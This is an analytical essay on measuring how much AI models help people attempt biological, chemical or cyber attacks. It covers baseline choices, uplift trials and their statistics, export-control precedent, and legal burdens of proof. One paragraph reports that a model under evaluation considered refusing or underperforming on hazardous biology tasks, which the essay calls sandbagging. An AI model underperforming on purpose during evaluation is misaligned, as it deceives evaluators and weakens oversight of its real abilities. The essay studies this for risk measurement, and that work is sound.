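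A regulator could estimate the old baseline instead. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* estimates risk without language models from the historical frequency of incidents, case studies and expert judgement. To test how critically a cybersecurity expert would read, the researchers falsified three of the 12 probabilities he was due to review, along with the reasons for them. A regulator could copy this check. Baseline estimates like these are most useful for crimes with a long record. There have been too few biological attacks to tell from the record whether novices would have succeeded 5% or 2% of the time.

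Researchers could also freeze the baseline by preserving AI tools that were public at an earlier date. Open-weight models are unusually good for this because, as AISI notes, their providers cannot change or withdraw them. A lab could give a control group the same Llama 2 that people downloaded in 2023, along with an archive of web pages from that year. This baseline is easier to test than one without any AI, because researchers cannot preserve a population of people who have never used a chatbot.

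The most practical method is to fix the baseline as a number rather than try to preserve the conditions of a past date. Researchers run a careful trial once and use the control group's success rate from then on. If that rate is 5% and the threshold is ten points, the law would cover any model with which at least 15% of people succeed. The law then becomes a capability test, so later trials need no control group. They still need the same task, marked in the same way and given to similar people, and the task must stay secret so that developers cannot train their models on it.

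Uplift measured against a recorded baseline includes any progress unrelated to AI. Suppose the success rate without AI is 5% when the baseline is recorded, better laboratory kits later raise it to 9%, and 17% succeed with a new model. The measured uplift would be 12 points, but four of them would come from the kits. The Frontier Model Forum similarly objects that threats change for reasons unrelated to AI. As models improve, nearly all of them will also eventually cross any frozen threshold. The law would still correctly classify them as dangerous, but it would no longer distinguish the riskiest models from the rest.

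### Leaving AI out of the baseline

Excluding AI sources from the baseline, as SB 53 does, deals with the problem of the laboratory kits. The control group uses today's kits and websites but no AI, and 9% succeed. The model's uplift is then eight percentage points, which is AI's contribution. Researchers can run this comparison now with real people, and the release of a rival's model does not affect it.

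As public tools improve, a world without AI becomes impossible to find. If laboratory software, search engines and textbooks all include AI, a control group without it might have to use tools that are no longer in ordinary use. Researchers could limit the group to web pages saved before ChatGPT came out in late 2022, but that would bring back most of the difficulties of a baseline frozen at a past date, which becomes impossible to recreate.

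If the baseline excludes public AI tools, the measured uplift also includes help that people could still get if the model were blocked, such as help that half the country already gets from an open-weight model. The regulator would therefore have to consider these alternatives separately when choosing a remedy.

### A cap on the total

A law could compare each release with the last public model but cap the total that all releases may add. In the opening example, the first three releases would add 18 points in total, and the fourth would exceed a 20-point cap.

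If every measurement is exact, adding up the increases from each model to the next (from 5% to 11%, from 11% to 17% and so on) gives the same result as comparing the latest model with a frozen baseline. The advantage is that nobody has to recreate the starting point. Statisticians build long price indexes in a similar way, by comparing each year's prices with the previous year's and linking the results.

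But errors also accumulate across the series. Suppose each trial measures the increase to within four points, which can take about 1,200 people in each group when success rates are near 50%. After ten trials, random errors alone could make the total wrong by almost 13 points. Systematic errors are worse because they don't cancel out. If every developer understated its own increase by two points, the total after ten releases would be 20 points too low, which is as much as the whole cap.

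A cap also creates a shared allowance that one company can use up. In the example, the fourth developer triggers the law although it added no more than any of the first three. A small company that added only three points could push the total over the cap. Developers would have a reason to release early, while some of the allowance remained. A regulator could auction or divide the allowance, but it seems strange to give companies a tradable right to make biological weapons easier to build.

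### Periodic resets

Another answer is to let the baseline move only when a regulator updates it. The regulator would test the available tools, publish its finding, and keep that finding as the baseline for a set period. Developers would know what they had to measure, and researchers could run comparisons with tools that still exist. CAISI and AISI already do much of the technical work when they compare an open model with earlier closed ones, although similar scores on a hacking test don't measure how much either model helps a person.

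Suppose companies make four releases a year, each adding six points, and the regulator resets the baseline every January. In the first year, the models exceed the original 5% baseline by 6, 12, 18 and 24 points, so the last three trigger the ten-point law. If all four are public, the baseline rises to 29% in January, and the next release exceeds it by only six points. Three of the four models trigger the law each year, compared with none under a continuously moving baseline.

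However, each reset removes 24 points of earlier growth from the calculation. A developer could also wait for January and release its model just after the reset. If open-weight models are only about three months behind, a finding from last January may describe tools that few people still use. Developers would complain that their models were being compared with obsolete ones, but issuing a finding every month would bring back the original drift.

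The regulator could reduce the damage by not raising the baseline automatically. It might leave closed chatbots out of the baseline, or count open models only when choosing a remedy. Each reset of the baseline would then be a reasoned decision that people could challenge, but it would also be a political one, and companies would press for a higher baseline each time.

### Foreign availability in export control

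US export control is one example of a baseline that moves through official findings. Under a procedure called *foreign availability*, the government can lift a national-security control on a product if the countries it targets can already get a comparable one elsewhere. Congress set out the procedure in the Export Administration Act of 1979 and later amended it. Another law replaced the act in 2018, but the Commerce Department kept its foreign availability regulations.

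Those regulations have four main criteria:

- The alternative comes from a source outside the United States.
- The country in question can actually obtain it.
- It is of comparable quality, judged by features such as its function, performance and service life.
- There is enough of it to make the American control ineffective.

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security assesses the evidence, and the Secretary of Commerce makes the decision. A company or an advisory committee of experts from industry and government can request an assessment, or the bureau can start one itself. The department publishes the result.

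Officials used the procedure mainly in the last years of the Cold War and have seldom used it since. In July 1989, Commerce Secretary Robert Mosbacher lifted controls on a common class of personal computer after finding that Soviet-bloc countries could get similar machines elsewhere. Defense Secretary Dick Cheney objected. In 2015, after a request from a chip industry trade association, the Commerce Department found that China already had access to comparable equipment for etching silicon chips. The United States later placed new controls on some advanced etching tools, so the 2015 finding did not settle the matter for every later generation of the technology.

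This procedure is slow for AI because an assessment takes months, and a new open-weight model can change the answer before it ends. But the procedure has several features that the comparison clauses in AI bills lack. An official must examine a rival product before its availability can excuse anyone. The criteria treat quality and quantity separately, which would matter for open-weight models too large for most people to run. The finding is also public, so competitors and critics can see the baseline.

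The 1979 act, as amended, also let the President keep a control in place despite foreign availability if lifting it would harm national security, but he then had to negotiate with other governments to cut off the alternative supply. If the talks failed within six months, or 18 months with an extension, the control had to end. The rule treats the baseline as something governments can try to lower. The same approach could work for a foreign company's closed chatbot, but not for an open-weight model already in circulation.

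The rule about foreign sources would need the most adjustment. Export officials ignore American alternatives because the US government can control those as well. Nationality is a poor test for AI models because the government cannot recall downloaded copies of a model, whether it is American, like Amazon's Ergo, or foreign, like Kimi K3.1 Pro. A closer equivalent would count an alternative in the baseline only if the regulator can neither withdraw it nor make its owner improve the safeguards.

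## What trials of AI uplift have measured

A rule about which alternatives count in the baseline is of little use unless someone can measure a new model against them. The most direct method is an uplift trial, in which researchers give some people the model and others only the baseline tools, then compare how well the two groups do. The main published trials concern biological, chemical and similar weapons, and most were too small to detect anything but a very large effect.

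### How a trial works

An uplift trial is designed much like a drug trial. In the summer of 2025, the research organisation Active Site ran the largest one yet in a working laboratory, with 153 novices from the Boston area who came in five days a week for eight weeks. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes each stage.

The researchers excluded anyone with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques, because a law about novices needs evidence from them. An independent statistician then randomly assigned 77 people to a group with AI and 76 to a group without it. If the participants had chosen their own groups, the most enthusiastic chatbot users might have joined the AI group, and their skill could have looked like an effect of the models.

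The control group could use search engines, videos, online textbooks and scientific papers. Firewalls blocked chatbots and the AI answers in search results. They also blocked email and messaging apps so that participants couldn't ask friends for help. The AI group had the same websites plus the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety filters switched off. The control group therefore provided a pre-AI baseline, using the internet of mid-2025 without AI.

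Both groups attempted five laboratory tasks that resemble steps in making a virus, using a harmless one. They received goals but no instructions. Staff tested the samples without knowing which group had produced them, so their expectations could not affect the scores. Before the trial began, the researchers registered a participant's completion of all three central tasks as their main measure of success. The trial allowed so many comparisons that a researcher who chose the measure afterwards could probably have found one to support either conclusion.

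### From written plans to laboratory work

The first controlled studies measured only the quality of what participants wrote. In OpenAI's study, published in January 2024, 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students answered questions about how someone might create a biological threat. Some had only the internet, and others also had GPT-4. GPT-4 raised the experts' average accuracy score by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25. OpenAI called this at most a mild uplift, and the differences were too small to rule out chance.

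RAND published a similar study that month, in which 15 small teams planned a biological attack with or without a language model from the summer of 2023. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty et al., 2026) reports that the plans written with a model were not significantly more workable than those written without one. The p-value was 0.64, which means that if the models made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large 64% of the time.

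Because writing a plan is easier than carrying it out, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues tested AI's help with hands-on work in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025). Ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory, all new to this kind of work, tried to make bacteria produce a harmless protein. Three of the five with OpenAI's o1 model finished at the first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. If the model made no difference, a result at least this favourable to it would still occur about one time in four. The researchers present the study as a pilot. They also found that people without AI could mostly manage the procedure, especially as experts helped anyone who got stuck, so a model had little room to improve the results.

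Active Site's tasks had the opposite problem. Only four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three central tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The uplift ratio was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. This is good evidence against a fivefold uplift on these tasks, but it is compatible with a doubling. The data make a gain of more than about seven percentage points unlikely. A developer could cite the trial to show that these models fell below a fivefold or ten-point threshold, but not that they fell below a twofold one.

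The choice of task could change that conclusion. In the task of keeping human cells alive and growing, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the control group. That 13.5-point lead exceeds a ten-point threshold, although the ratio is only 1.2 and the result narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked across four of the tasks. The models seem to have helped people start and get further, but not finish. Hong and her co-authors combined the evidence from all five tasks and estimated an uplift ratio of about 1.4 for a typical task, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62.

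Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single chatbot, perhaps because a video shows what a text can only describe.

### Questions and plans on a computer

Novices have gained much more from AI when the whole task is done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult questions and exercises from eight sets, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Accuracy was about 5% with the internet alone and over 17% with a choice of AI models. The headline figure of 4.16 is an odds ratio. The uplift ratio, which is accuracy with AI divided by accuracy without it, is closer to 3.5.

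In one exercise, the AI group scored lower than the control group, 53% to 58%. Everyone who attempted it had received the scientific paper that explained the method. The researchers suspect that this removed the need to search for the paper, a step where AI might have helped. The result is uncertain because some models refused to answer and the participants' instructions were missing a section by mistake. But it suggests that uplift depends on whether the baseline assumes a person has already found the right publication. A developer who relies on SB 53's exclusion for public information makes roughly that assumption.

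Amazon's trial of a model it had not yet released is among the largest so far. Gupta and colleagues, most of whom work or have worked at Amazon, recruited 527 people to plan a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack, and gave each participant a fictional attacker's life story and budget. No participant had a degree in the relevant subject, but everyone outside the nuclear group was required to have taken at least one relevant college course. The control group had an ordinary search engine. Experts scored the plans without knowing which ones had involved AI.

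The researchers compared plans that people wrote from scratch with and without the model. On a second day, they gave the model to some of the control group and measured how much it improved their existing plans. To count as material, uplift had to be statistically significant and equal to at least a tenth of the scoring scale in both comparisons. Only the radiological plans met this test. Amazon then trained the model to resist such requests and updated its filters, and a repeat of the trial found no material uplift.

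Gupta and colleagues also asked the experts whether the model's instructions were as good as those of an experienced teacher with a doctorate. The experts said yes for 19% to 69% of the plans, depending on the type of weapon, which was above the study's limit of 10% in every case. An absolute standard such as SB 53's "expert-level assistance" might therefore cover this model for all four types of weapon, while a comparison with a search engine would cover it for only one.

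### The trials in Anthropic's system cards

The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, compared seven developers in July 2025. It listed an uplift trial only for Anthropic and left out OpenAI's 2024 study. In Anthropic's trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon, and the control group had only basic internet resources.

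Anthropic publishes its trials in system cards, the documents that accompany its new models. The April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a trial in which biologists with doctorates were asked to write a long virology protocol. Graders checked each protocol for 18 errors, any of which would make the procedure fail. The 12 people with Mythos Preview made 4.3 of these errors on average, significantly fewer than the six people with only the internet.

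The same trial shows how noisy results from small groups can be. People with Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 errors, while an earlier group with the previous model, Opus 4.5, averaged 5.6, which would suggest that the newer model helped less. The Opus 4.5 group had four days instead of three, which might explain the difference, but so might chance, since each group had only ten people.

Anthropic states that it measures uplift against the tools available in 2023. A control group searching today's web is an imperfect substitute for that baseline. The company considers a result notable if people with the model average fewer than 1.8 errors. This is a test of capability, since it involves no comparison with the control group.

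Later cards contain fewer comparisons. In June 2026, for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic compared seven chemists who had the model with three who had only the internet, and reported significant uplift. It describes no control group for the five teams that worked on biological scenarios. The September card for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports no internet-only group for either field. Anthropic says in that card that it may skip uplift trials for models that do not advance the frontier, because the results are unlikely to change its assessment. It treats these models as able to help novices significantly with known weapons and applies safeguards, although it says nobody can be fully confident that they provide that much help. A company can choose to apply safeguards as a precaution without proving any uplift.

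All these trials use some version of internet access without AI as their baseline. Anthropic also included groups that used older Claude models, which allows a comparison with the developer's own previous model. None of the trials includes a control group that used a rival's model or the best open-weight model, so they provide no direct evidence of uplift under a law that uses either as its baseline.

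### How many people a trial needs

Suppose a trial must distinguish a success rate of *p₀* with the baseline tools from a rate of *p₁* with the model. A standard approximation is:

people per group = 7.85 × [*p₀*(1 − *p₀*) + *p₁*(1 − *p₁*)] ÷ (*p₁* − *p₀*)²

The number 7.85 comes from the conventional choice of a 5% chance of a false alarm if the model makes no difference and an 80% chance, called power, of detecting a real difference of the stated size. For success rates of 5% and 10%, the formula gives 7.85 × (0.0475 + 0.09) ÷ 0.0025, or about 430 people in each group.

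| Success with baseline tools | Success with the model | Uplift ratio | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 2 | About 2,300 |
| 1% | 5% | 5 | About 280 |
| 5% | 10% | 2 | About 430 |
| 5% | 25% | 5 | About 46 |
| 40% | 60% | 1.5 | About 94 |

The actual trials have been much smaller than 430 per group:

| Trial | People with AI | People without AI | What the researchers judged |
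|---|---|---|---|
| Romero-Severson and colleagues | 5 | 5 | Laboratory work |
| Anthropic, chemistry | 7 | 3 | Written plans |
| Anthropic, virology | 12 | 6 | Written protocols |
| Gupta and colleagues, for each type of weapon | 35–49 | 85–92 | Written plans |
| Hong and colleagues | 77 | 76 | Laboratory work |

Active Site's trial had fewer than a fifth of the people it would need to distinguish a 5% success rate from a 10% one. Its researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, expecting a larger effect and an easier task. At the rates they saw, a near-doubling from 6.6% to about 12% would have had only a 36% chance of being statistically significant.

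Fixing this by recruiting more people would be expensive. Each participant had 39 four-hour sessions, so 860 people would need about 134,000 hours in the laboratory.

Lower uplift thresholds take larger trials to test. Vaccaro and colleagues want 95% power to detect a fivefold uplift, which takes about 76 people per group at a baseline of 5%. Active Site's trial was that large, so a legislature that sets a fivefold threshold can test it with a trial no larger than one already run, provided that the baseline isn't much lower than 5%. Testing a twofold threshold at the same baseline and power would take more than 700 people per group.

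Trials that score plans on a scale can be smaller than trials that only record a pass or a fail, because each participant's result carries more information. With 45 people in one group and 90 in the other, as in much of Amazon's trial, researchers have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about half a standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. Amazon's test was stricter than this calculation assumes, because it applied a Bonferroni correction for the many scores it compared. The correction reduces false alarms but makes a real danger easier to miss, so Vaccaro and colleagues want researchers to publish the uncorrected results as well.

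A small trial that finds a significant effect tends to exaggerate its size, because the trial could only have detected a large gap. Anthropic's groups of 12 and six may show that Mythos Preview helped, but they are a poor basis for deciding whether it helped twice or five times as much as a legal threshold allows.

### Why a trial can mislead

Even a large trial measures performance on a safe substitute, because researchers can't ask volunteers to make a weapon. Active Site supplied the laboratory and the materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain, and let people practise the steps separately. Amazon's experts had to estimate whether each plan would work, since nobody could try it. Vaccaro and colleagues propose first checking whether results on a safe task explain at least a quarter of the variation in results on similar safe tasks. Passing that check would make the substitute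 more credible, but researchers can't extend it to the weapon itself.

Members of the control group may also use AI when they are not supposed to. Four of the 76 in Active Site's trial admitted to doing so occasionally, and leaving them out did not change the conclusions. Zhang and colleagues could not rule it out, though most of the people doing the written tasks were hourly staff with little reason to cheat. If the true success rates are 5% without AI and 25% with it, and a tenth of the control group secretly uses the model, the control group's rate rises to 7% and the uplift ratio falls from 5 to about 3.6. The model would then no longer meet a fivefold threshold, even though the difference in success rates would fall only from 20 percentage points to 18.

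Uplift also depends on how well people use the model. In Zhang's study, AI models working alone often did better than novices who had access to them. On one set of molecular biology questions, the best model scored 49% alone, while the assisted novices scored 25%. Many attackers would be no more skilled than these volunteers, but a determined one could practise for months. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend that every trial include the AI alone as a third group, to show how much of its ability the users failed to draw out.

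A model might recognise a test and deliberately perform below its real ability, which researchers call sandbagging. Anthropic saw hints of this before it released Claude Mythos 5. The version used in its trials, which had no safeguards, considered refusing or underperforming on a small fraction of hazardous biology tasks. Anthropic does not think this significantly affected its conclusions. Sandbagging makes uplift look smaller even in a randomised trial, because it weakens the help that everyone in the AI group receives.

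Trials also go out of date quickly. Active Site finished its laboratory work in August 2025 and published the results in February 2026. By November, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) had reviewed the participants' notebooks and chat records. Their paper, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found that the 2025 models had often given bad advice that 2026 models do not repeat.

Their evidence comes from one task, in which participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA before assembling them. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right materials. Only 12 of them completed the task, which suggested that the rest lacked manual skill. But many had also requested wrong pieces, and only 29 went on to use a combination and a method that could have worked. The success rate at the practical stage could therefore have been as high as 41% (12 of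 29) instead of 21% (12 of 56). Newer models might have given many of the others a chance to succeed. The trial is still good evidence about the models of mid-2025, but using it to clear a model released today would be unsafe.

### Hacking and the Mythos review

The best-known evidence about hacking comes from tests of AI models working alone. After Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability, Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). It found a clear jump in the model's ability to turn software flaws into working attacks, and put the model about seven months ahead of the earlier trend. The practical gain in finding flaws was unclear.

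"Ahead of trend" compares Mythos Preview with earlier AI models, so it uses a post-AI baseline. It does not measure how much more damage a criminal could do with Mythos Preview than with older hacking tools.

Uplift in finding flaws is harder to judge because the baseline is already high. Security researchers had long used automated tools to look for flaws, and earlier AI models could help. Mythos Preview's selected users found more than 10,000 flaws, but that total doesn't measure uplift, because the same people might have found some of them with their existing tools if they had searched equally hard.

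A trial could answer the question by giving similar teams the same software to attack and the same number of hours, with some teams using Mythos Preview and the rest using older tools. It would avoid some of the problems of the biology trials, because researchers can safely attack software on an isolated network and see whether the attack works. But it would still measure how people perform with a model. When a model can carry out an attack without human help, it might be better to compare it with the best automated tools running alone.

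### Benchmarks, expert ratings and risk models

Benchmarks, standard tests that a model takes by itself, cost far less than trials. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virologists on questions about their own specialities, according to a post by one of the researchers on Active Site's trial from METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. But the trial's novices, who had o3 and other leading models that summer, completed the central tasks no more often than people without AI.

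A benchmark score is an absolute measure of what a model can do. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, introduces 100 tasks that test how well AI agents interpret laboratory data. Researchers can use the results to compare agents, but to measure uplift they would also need to know how well people do on the same tasks with and without an agent.

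A model's score when working alone does not reliably indicate how well a person with AI assistance will score. On Zhang's molecular biology questions, the best model alone scored nearly twice as high as the assisted novices. On another test of short-answer questions, the assisted novices scored 28% and the best model alone scored 21%.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest using past trials to estimate how uplift rises with benchmark scores. Researchers could then predict a new model's uplift and run a trial only when the prediction is worrying, which could save a lot of time. But there are few trials to learn from so far, and they differ in their tasks, participants and scoring. A prediction for a much more capable model would also depend on the old relationship still holding.

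Expert ratings are another common substitute. In Anthropic's tests, specialists work with a model and rate its help from 0 (nothing useful beyond textbooks or a simple web search) to 4 (the kind of insight that few experts could provide). The specialists have to imagine the baseline of textbooks and web search. In the September card, two chemists rated Claude Mythos 5.1 as comparable to a knowledgeable expert and a third gave it a 0. Similarly, graders in the June card estimated that some agricultural research plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI, while teams with Claude Mythos 5 took 16 hours. This may indicate an enormous uplift, but no team attempted the work without AI.

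A risk model at least calculates the right quantity, which is the marginal risk over a pre-AI baseline. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) multiplies attempts, success rate and harm, much as in the earlier calculation of disasters per year, and takes the difference between the results with and without AI. Unlike an uplift trial, this method can include an increase in the number of attackers.

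The numbers are hard to find. For cybercrime, Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate of $500 billion in damage a year without AI, with a plausible range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. If AI raised that by a tenth, it would add $50 billion, or between $10 billion and $100 billion across the range. Most of their other figures, including how much AI raises the chance of success, are their own illustrative assumptions. For biological weapons, they conclude that the evidence is too thin to support a number.

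Experts can estimate missing figures, and Active Site's trial allowed a rare check on such estimates. Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the central tasks. Those predictions imply an uplift ratio of 2.25, but the observed ratio was 0.79. The trial was too small to rule out that AI access doubles the completion rate, but the forecasters clearly underestimated how hard the tasks were.

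Forecasters also expected overall risk to rise by less than the uplift among novices. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, they thought that if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would double. A smaller rise makes sense because such outbreaks could also come from laboratory accidents or from trained attackers who need no help with the basics.

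## Proving uplift in court

When two sides dispute a model's uplift, a court may have little evidence beyond small trials, benchmarks and forecasts. If that evidence is inconclusive, the court must still rule, and the side with the burden of proof loses. Which side that is depends on whether a regulator wants to stop a model before anyone is hurt, a government wants a penalty for a missing or false report, or a victim wants damages after an attack.

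| Setting | Who must prove the case | What they must show | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency order under the July FRONTIER Act | Secretary of Commerce | The model presents an imminent catastrophic risk | "Adequate evidence" |
| Court challenge to a final order | The developer | The order is arbitrary or unlawful | The judge largely defers to the Secretary on the facts |
| Penalty under SB 53 | California's Attorney General | The developer broke a duty to publish, report or be truthful | More likely than not |
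| Damages suit | The injured person | The developer was legally at fault and caused the injury | More likely than not |

### Stopping a model before any harm

The FRONTIER Act, in the text that reached the U.S. House of Representatives in July, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", meaning one that is present or impending. The procedure has four stages:

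1. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination and issues a provisional order. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too close.
2. The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing. The Secretary must hold it and decide within 30 days of the request, and must show the developer all the information behind the order.
3. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most. To keep the restriction, the Secretary must issue a final order with written facts and reasons. It lasts 90 days and can be renewed on a new finding.
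4. The developer can challenge the final order in the federal district court in Washington, DC.

At the hearing, the Secretary must show that "adequate evidence supports the order". The bill does not define adequate evidence. Federal procurement rules use the same phrase for suspending a contractor, where it means enough information to support a reasonable belief. If a court adopted that meaning, the Secretary could restrict a model without showing that it was more likely than not to be dangerous. The Secretary also decides the outcome of the hearing, so the developer gets no independent judge until the fourth stage.

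The deadlines leave no time for a new laboratory trial. Participants in Active Site's trial worked for eight weeks, longer than a provisional order can last. The Secretary would instead have to rely on computer-based tests, expert ratings and trials of older models. If the Commerce Department has already published methods for judging such risks, the Secretary must apply them before making the finding for a final order. If the department published a standard baseline in advance, it would not have to argue for one in an emergency.

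A judge reviewing the final order would defer to the agency more on facts than on law. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. NRDC* (1983), a case about nuclear waste, the Supreme Court told judges to defer most when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science. An estimate of how much a new model helps novices is that kind of prediction. But since *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), federal judges have had to decide for themselves what a statute means. The judge would probably accept the Secretary's figure for uplift over a search engine, then decide independently whether assistance from a rival's AI model counts as "publicly available". That decision could settle the case if the model has an equally capable open-weight rival.

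The baseline can also change while an order is in force. The Secretary must base each renewal on the facts at that time, and must lift an order once the model would no longer present an imminent catastrophic risk. Suppose the Secretary suspends a model in March because nobody else offers the same help with weapons, and a foreign company releases an equally capable open-weight model in May. If public AI models count toward the baseline, the help is now publicly available, and the developer can apply to have the order lifted. The Secretary must answer the application within 14 days.

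In September, the legislation tracker LegiScan's page *US HB9925* still listed only the July text of the bill, which was waiting in a House committee. Trahan's later revision sets no binding safety standards, so officials using its power to block a model would probably have to justify the order by arguing that the model is dangerous, rather than by pointing to a broken standard.

### Penalties under SB 53

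SB 53 does not forbid releasing a dangerous model, so California cannot sue just to have a model declared dangerous. A judge would consider the definition of catastrophic risk only in a case about another of the developer's duties that depends on it. Only the Attorney General can sue, for up to $1 million per violation.

One such duty is to report critical safety incidents. These include "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk", according to the statutory text on Counsel Stack, an online legal library. Suppose a terrorist kills 60 people with help from a chatbot and the developer files no report. The developer could argue that the chatbot only repeated information from public websites, so the risk fell under the exclusion and there was nothing to report. The court would then have to compare the chatbot's answers with what was online.

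It is unclear who would have to prove that comparison. Courts usually expect a party that relies on an exception to prove that it applies, as the Supreme Court did in *Meacham v. Knolls Atomic Power Laboratory* (2008), where an employer claimed an exemption from age-discrimination law. But SB 53 puts its exclusion inside the definition, so a developer could argue that the Attorney General has to prove every part of the definition, including that no similar public source exists. Proving that something appears nowhere on the internet is close to impossible, so the outcome might depend on who has the burden of proof.

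SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. A developer that wrongly denied that its model gave any uplift could therefore avoid a penalty. Few good experiments have measured uplift, so many different estimates are reasonable.

The state may find it easiest to prove a case against a large developer that broke its own published framework, which SB 53 also penalises. The court would then apply whatever baseline the company had written down. OpenAI's biological threshold refers to the tools available in 2021, so OpenAI could not answer a charge of ignoring it by pointing to a model a rival released last month. Violations of a vaguer framework would be harder to prove, which gives companies a reason to write vague ones.

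No public enforcement action appears to have been brought under SB 53 so far, and no court appears to have ruled on its definition. The July version of the FRONTIER Act might have prevented any such action or ruling, since it would have barred states from imposing their own duties on developers in this area. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan lists SB 53 among the laws that version was aimed at. The revised version would leave stronger state laws in place.

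### The doubling rule in injury cases

A victim who sues for damages normally has to show that the injury would not have happened *but for* the defendant's wrongdoing. American courts have long struggled with this test in cases about toxic substances, because a tumour caused by a chemical usually looks the same as one that would have appeared anyway. They often use relative risk, which is the rate of disease among people exposed to the substance divided by the rate among unexposed people. The uplift ratio is the same calculation with successful attacks in place of disease.

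In the laboratory example used to compare baselines, 17% of novices succeed with the new model and 5% succeed with the tools of 2021. Suppose 10,000 would-be attackers use the new model and succeed at the same rate as the novices. Then 1,700 attacks succeed, 500 of which would also have succeeded with the older tools. The other 1,200, or 71%, would have failed. If nothing else is known about a particular successful attack, there is a 71% chance that it succeeded because of the model.

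With *R* as the ratio, the general formula is:

probability of causation = (*R* − 1) ÷ *R*

When the relative risk *R* is 2, the probability that the exposure caused the injury is exactly 50%. A ratio above 2 therefore meets the ordinary civil standard of "more likely than not". In 1995, a federal appeals court applied this reasoning to Bendectin, a morning-sickness drug that two families blamed for birth defects. The families lost because their experts could not show that the drug more than doubled the risk. Other courts treat a doubling as useful evidence but do not require it.

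| Alternative to the new model | Success with the alternative | Probability of causation |
|---|---|---|
| No tools | 1% | 94% |
| Tools of 2021 | 5% | 71% |
| Today's search, without AI | 6% | 65% |
| The developer's own last model | 9% | 47% |
| Best open-weight model | 14% | 18% |
| A competitor's model | 15% | 12% |

The victim wins if the alternative's success rate is below 8.5% and loses if it is higher. The attack, the model and the injury are the same in every row, so the outcome depends on the choice of baseline.

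A damages court would not normally use the tools of 2021 as its baseline, because the but-for test concerns what would have happened if the defendant had behaved properly. An attacker in 2026 would still have had the tools of 2026, including open-weight models. Ordinary injury law therefore has a moving post-AI baseline, the one least favourable to victims. A frozen baseline would apply only if a legislature wrote it into the law on damages.

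But the test is about one attacker, who might not have used the open model. If he would have used ordinary search instead, the probability of causation is 65%. If there is a chance *s* that he would have switched to the open model, the success rate without the new model is 6% plus 8*s* percentage points, which stays below 8.5% as long as *s* is less than about 31%. The victim therefore has to persuade the jury that the chance he would not have switched is more than about 69%.

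The baseline also depends on the kind of wrongdoing alleged. If the victim complains that the model's safeguards were too weak, the baseline is the same model with better safeguards. In the earlier example, safeguards cut the novices' success rate from 17% to 8%. If the attacker would have stayed with the safeguarded model, the probability of causation is 53%, just enough to win. If he would have switched to the open model after a refusal, the probability falls back to 18%.

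Epidemiologists Sander Greenland and James Robins have long objected that the formula can understate causation because it counts only the extra cases and misses those that an exposure brings forward. For example, a model might let someone carry out an attack in March that they would otherwise have managed in September. There would still be a good case that the model contributed to the deaths in March.

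The formula also assumes that everyone who succeeds with the weaker tool would succeed with the stronger one. Suppose 17 of 100 novices would succeed with the new model and 14 with the open one, but only 7 would succeed with both. Then 10 of the 17 who succeed with the new model would have failed with the open one, which is 59% rather than the formula's 18%. A trial that gives each person only one tool cannot measure this overlap, so the formula's answer is a minimum. Other evidence, such as a chat log in which the attacker complains that another model could not solve his problem, might show that the true figure is higher.

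### When several causes would each have been enough

If two fires, each large enough to destroy a house, merge and burn it down, neither passes the but-for test, because the other would have done the same damage. Courts usually avoid this strange result by treating both fires as causes.

Asbestos cases raised a similar problem on a much larger scale. A worker with lung disease might have breathed fibres from a dozen companies' products over 30 years, and no doctor could tell which fibres did the harm. In *Rutherford v. Owens-Illinois* (1997), the California Supreme Court let such workers win without tracing their cancer to particular fibres, if they showed that a company's product was a substantial factor in their risk of cancer. The Texas Supreme Court was stricter in *Bostic v. Georgia-Pacific* (2014). It did not require but-for causation either, but without direct evidence it expected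 proof that the defendant's product had more than doubled the worker's risk.

These rules would help the victims of an attacker who used two models that each gave him a complete set of instructions, because neither developer could escape liability by blaming the other. The rules fit less well if he used only the new model when an equally good open one was available online. The worker breathed every company's fibres, but this attacker never used the open model.

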